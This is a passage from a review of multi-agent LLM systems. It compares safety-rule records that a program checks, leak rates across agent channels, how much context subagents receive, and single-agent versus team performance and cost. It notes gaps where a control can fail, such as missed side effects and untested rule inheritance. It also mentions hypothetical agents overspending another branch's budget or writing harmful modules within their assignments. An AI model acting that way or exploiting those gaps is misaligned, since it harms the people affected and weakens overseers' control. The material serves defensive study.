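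A shared reward thus addresses the wrong-share fault inside a team. It does nothing to ensure that bad news reaches the people above it.

### A record that no handoff can drop

Rewards don't help an agent that never receives a rule. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, propose keeping safety rules outside the conversation altogether:

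1. Someone turns each important rule into a record with a test that a program can run, the range of actions it covers, a priority and an expiry date. The system signs the record, so nobody can alter it unnoticed.
2. An agent that receives a subtask also receives a permission limited to that subtask, which can't exceed the permission of the agent above it.
3. Before any critical action, such as deleting a file or sending data outside, a program works out what the action would do and checks this against the current rules and the agent's permission.
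4. The program allows or blocks the action and logs its decision.

If A forgot to pass on the root's ban on spending the other branch's budget and A1 tried to spend it, the payment would still be blocked by the program, which would check the record instead of A's message. The log would also help with reports sent up the hierarchy, since it doesn't depend on an agent's own account of what it did.

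Li and colleagues tested a small part of this on 4,979 recorded runs in which teams of agents handled private information. They compared a filter on the final answer with a check on every message and every entry in shared memory. The table shows how often forbidden information appeared.

| Where it appeared | No protection | Filter on the final answer | Check on every channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 27.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
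| Messages between agents | 68.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% | 46.7% | 2.7% |
| Any of these | 68.9% | 68.8% | 5.7% |

This is good evidence that a check on final answers misses most leaks, but weaker evidence for the whole proposal. The researchers removed text from old recordings, so no agent had to work with the shortened messages or had a chance to evade the check. They also did not test delegation, so nobody has yet shown that subtasks reliably inherit the rules, which is the feature that matters most in a tree.

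The paper answers several objections. Many instructions, such as "be careful with this data", are too vague for a program to test, so Li and colleagues would leave these to human review. Rules can conflict, so each has a priority. The system would check only critical actions to avoid slowing everything down.

Harms that nobody foresaw are harder to prevent. Limited permissions give some protection, because an agent allowed to edit only one folder can't damage another, even if nobody thought of the danger. But they don't help when a permitted action has an unexpected effect. In the sepsis teams, for example, a coder could write a harmful module while staying within its assignment. And if nobody realised that spending from the shared budget hurts the other branch, the record has no rule against it, and the program approves all four shortcuts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the program may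 miss side effects.

Blocking more actions for safety can also remove allowed content. In a further test on the same recordings, the strictest policy leaked nothing but removed everything the final answers were allowed to contain. A tuned policy kept all of the allowed content, with a forbidden exposure of 1.7%.

### Giving subagents the whole context

*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three amounts of context for subagents on 50 questions that required steps such as searching the web and reading files. Subagents got 43 right with only their instruction, 42 with the orchestrator's entire context, and 48 with a selection that the orchestrator made for each subtask. The sample is small, but sharing the full context, though simpler, clearly wasn't a remedy. Ruan and colleagues think the irrelevant material got in the way.

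Even with full context, an agent may stop paying attention to a constraint and break it. Gamage's agents had their formatting rules in the same conversation throughout, but some still broke them more often as the conversation grew.

The way a subtask is written may matter more than how much context comes with it. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that loaded written instructions into their own context with agents that passed them to a subagent. With ordinary instructions written by people, loading them worked as well or better. Subagents did better when each set of instructions stated what the subagent needed to receive and what it had to return. Stating both protects messages in each direction between the orchestrator and the subagent. The researchers derived these improved instructions from earlier successful runs on the same tasks,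 so a team facing a new kind of task might find it harder to write them.

### Using one agent instead

A single agent has no handoffs. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use a result from information theory to explain why this should help. A message that an agent writes from its context can't contain more information about the right answer than the context does. An ideal reader of the full context could write the same message and continue from there, so it does at least as well as any reader who sees only the message.

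Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens to answer multi-step questions. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% correct and the best team design 38.0%. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the figures were 29.0% and 37.0%. They also point out that real models use their context imperfectly, so when it is long or full of distractions, a team that filters it well can match or outperform a single agent.

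Zarov and colleagues made a similar comparison with their trained model. They tested a team with up to eight specialists against one agent that had to write as much text as the team, and against eight agents that worked separately before the same model picked an answer.

| Test (scores in %) | One agent | One agent, as much text as the team | Eight separate agents | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work | 21.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 37.0 |
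| Mathematical proofs | 23.8 | 38.8 | 34.8 | 39.0 |
| Hard search questions | 19.3 | 20.7 | 35.8 | 28.0 |
| Work at a command line | 48.3 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 41.6 |
| Fixing software | 27.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

On the tests where the team beat the ordinary single agent, a single agent allowed to write more achieved about four fifths of the team's gain. The team's main advantage was speed, because the single agent took about three times as long to write the same amount. Two other models, not trained for this kind of teamwork, did worse as teams than alone on 12 of 16 tests. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compared seven set-ups on ten benchmarks with GPT-4.1 and also found gains on some tasks and losses on others.

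Studies disagree on whether subagents use fewer tokens. In *RobotUse* (2026), a system for controlling robots, one long conversation used 4.9 times as many tokens as subagents and cost 2.4 times as much. It succeeded in 49 of 120 attempts, compared with 54 for subagents. Piriyakulkij and colleagues instead found that subagents used substantially more tokens.

Subagents save tokens when a subtask takes many steps and needs little background, because an agent normally rereads its whole conversation at every step. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, it reads about 5 million tokens in total. Ten subagents that take ten steps each read only 550,000, plus their briefings. They reread those briefings at every step too, so the saving disappears once each briefing reaches 45,000 tokens. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) estimates that separating independent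 subtasks would cut costs by 2% in the shortest sessions it examined and 30% in the longest. That estimate comes from replaying old sessions, so it doesn't show whether the work would have been as good.

Most of these comparisons measure correct answers and costs, not harm to people outside the task. They also assume that one agent could have all the information, which isn't possible when the controllers belong to different organisations or hold private files. A single agent can still have the wrong goal, such as serving only A's branch in the four-worker example, even though it can't lose a constraint or a report between controllers.
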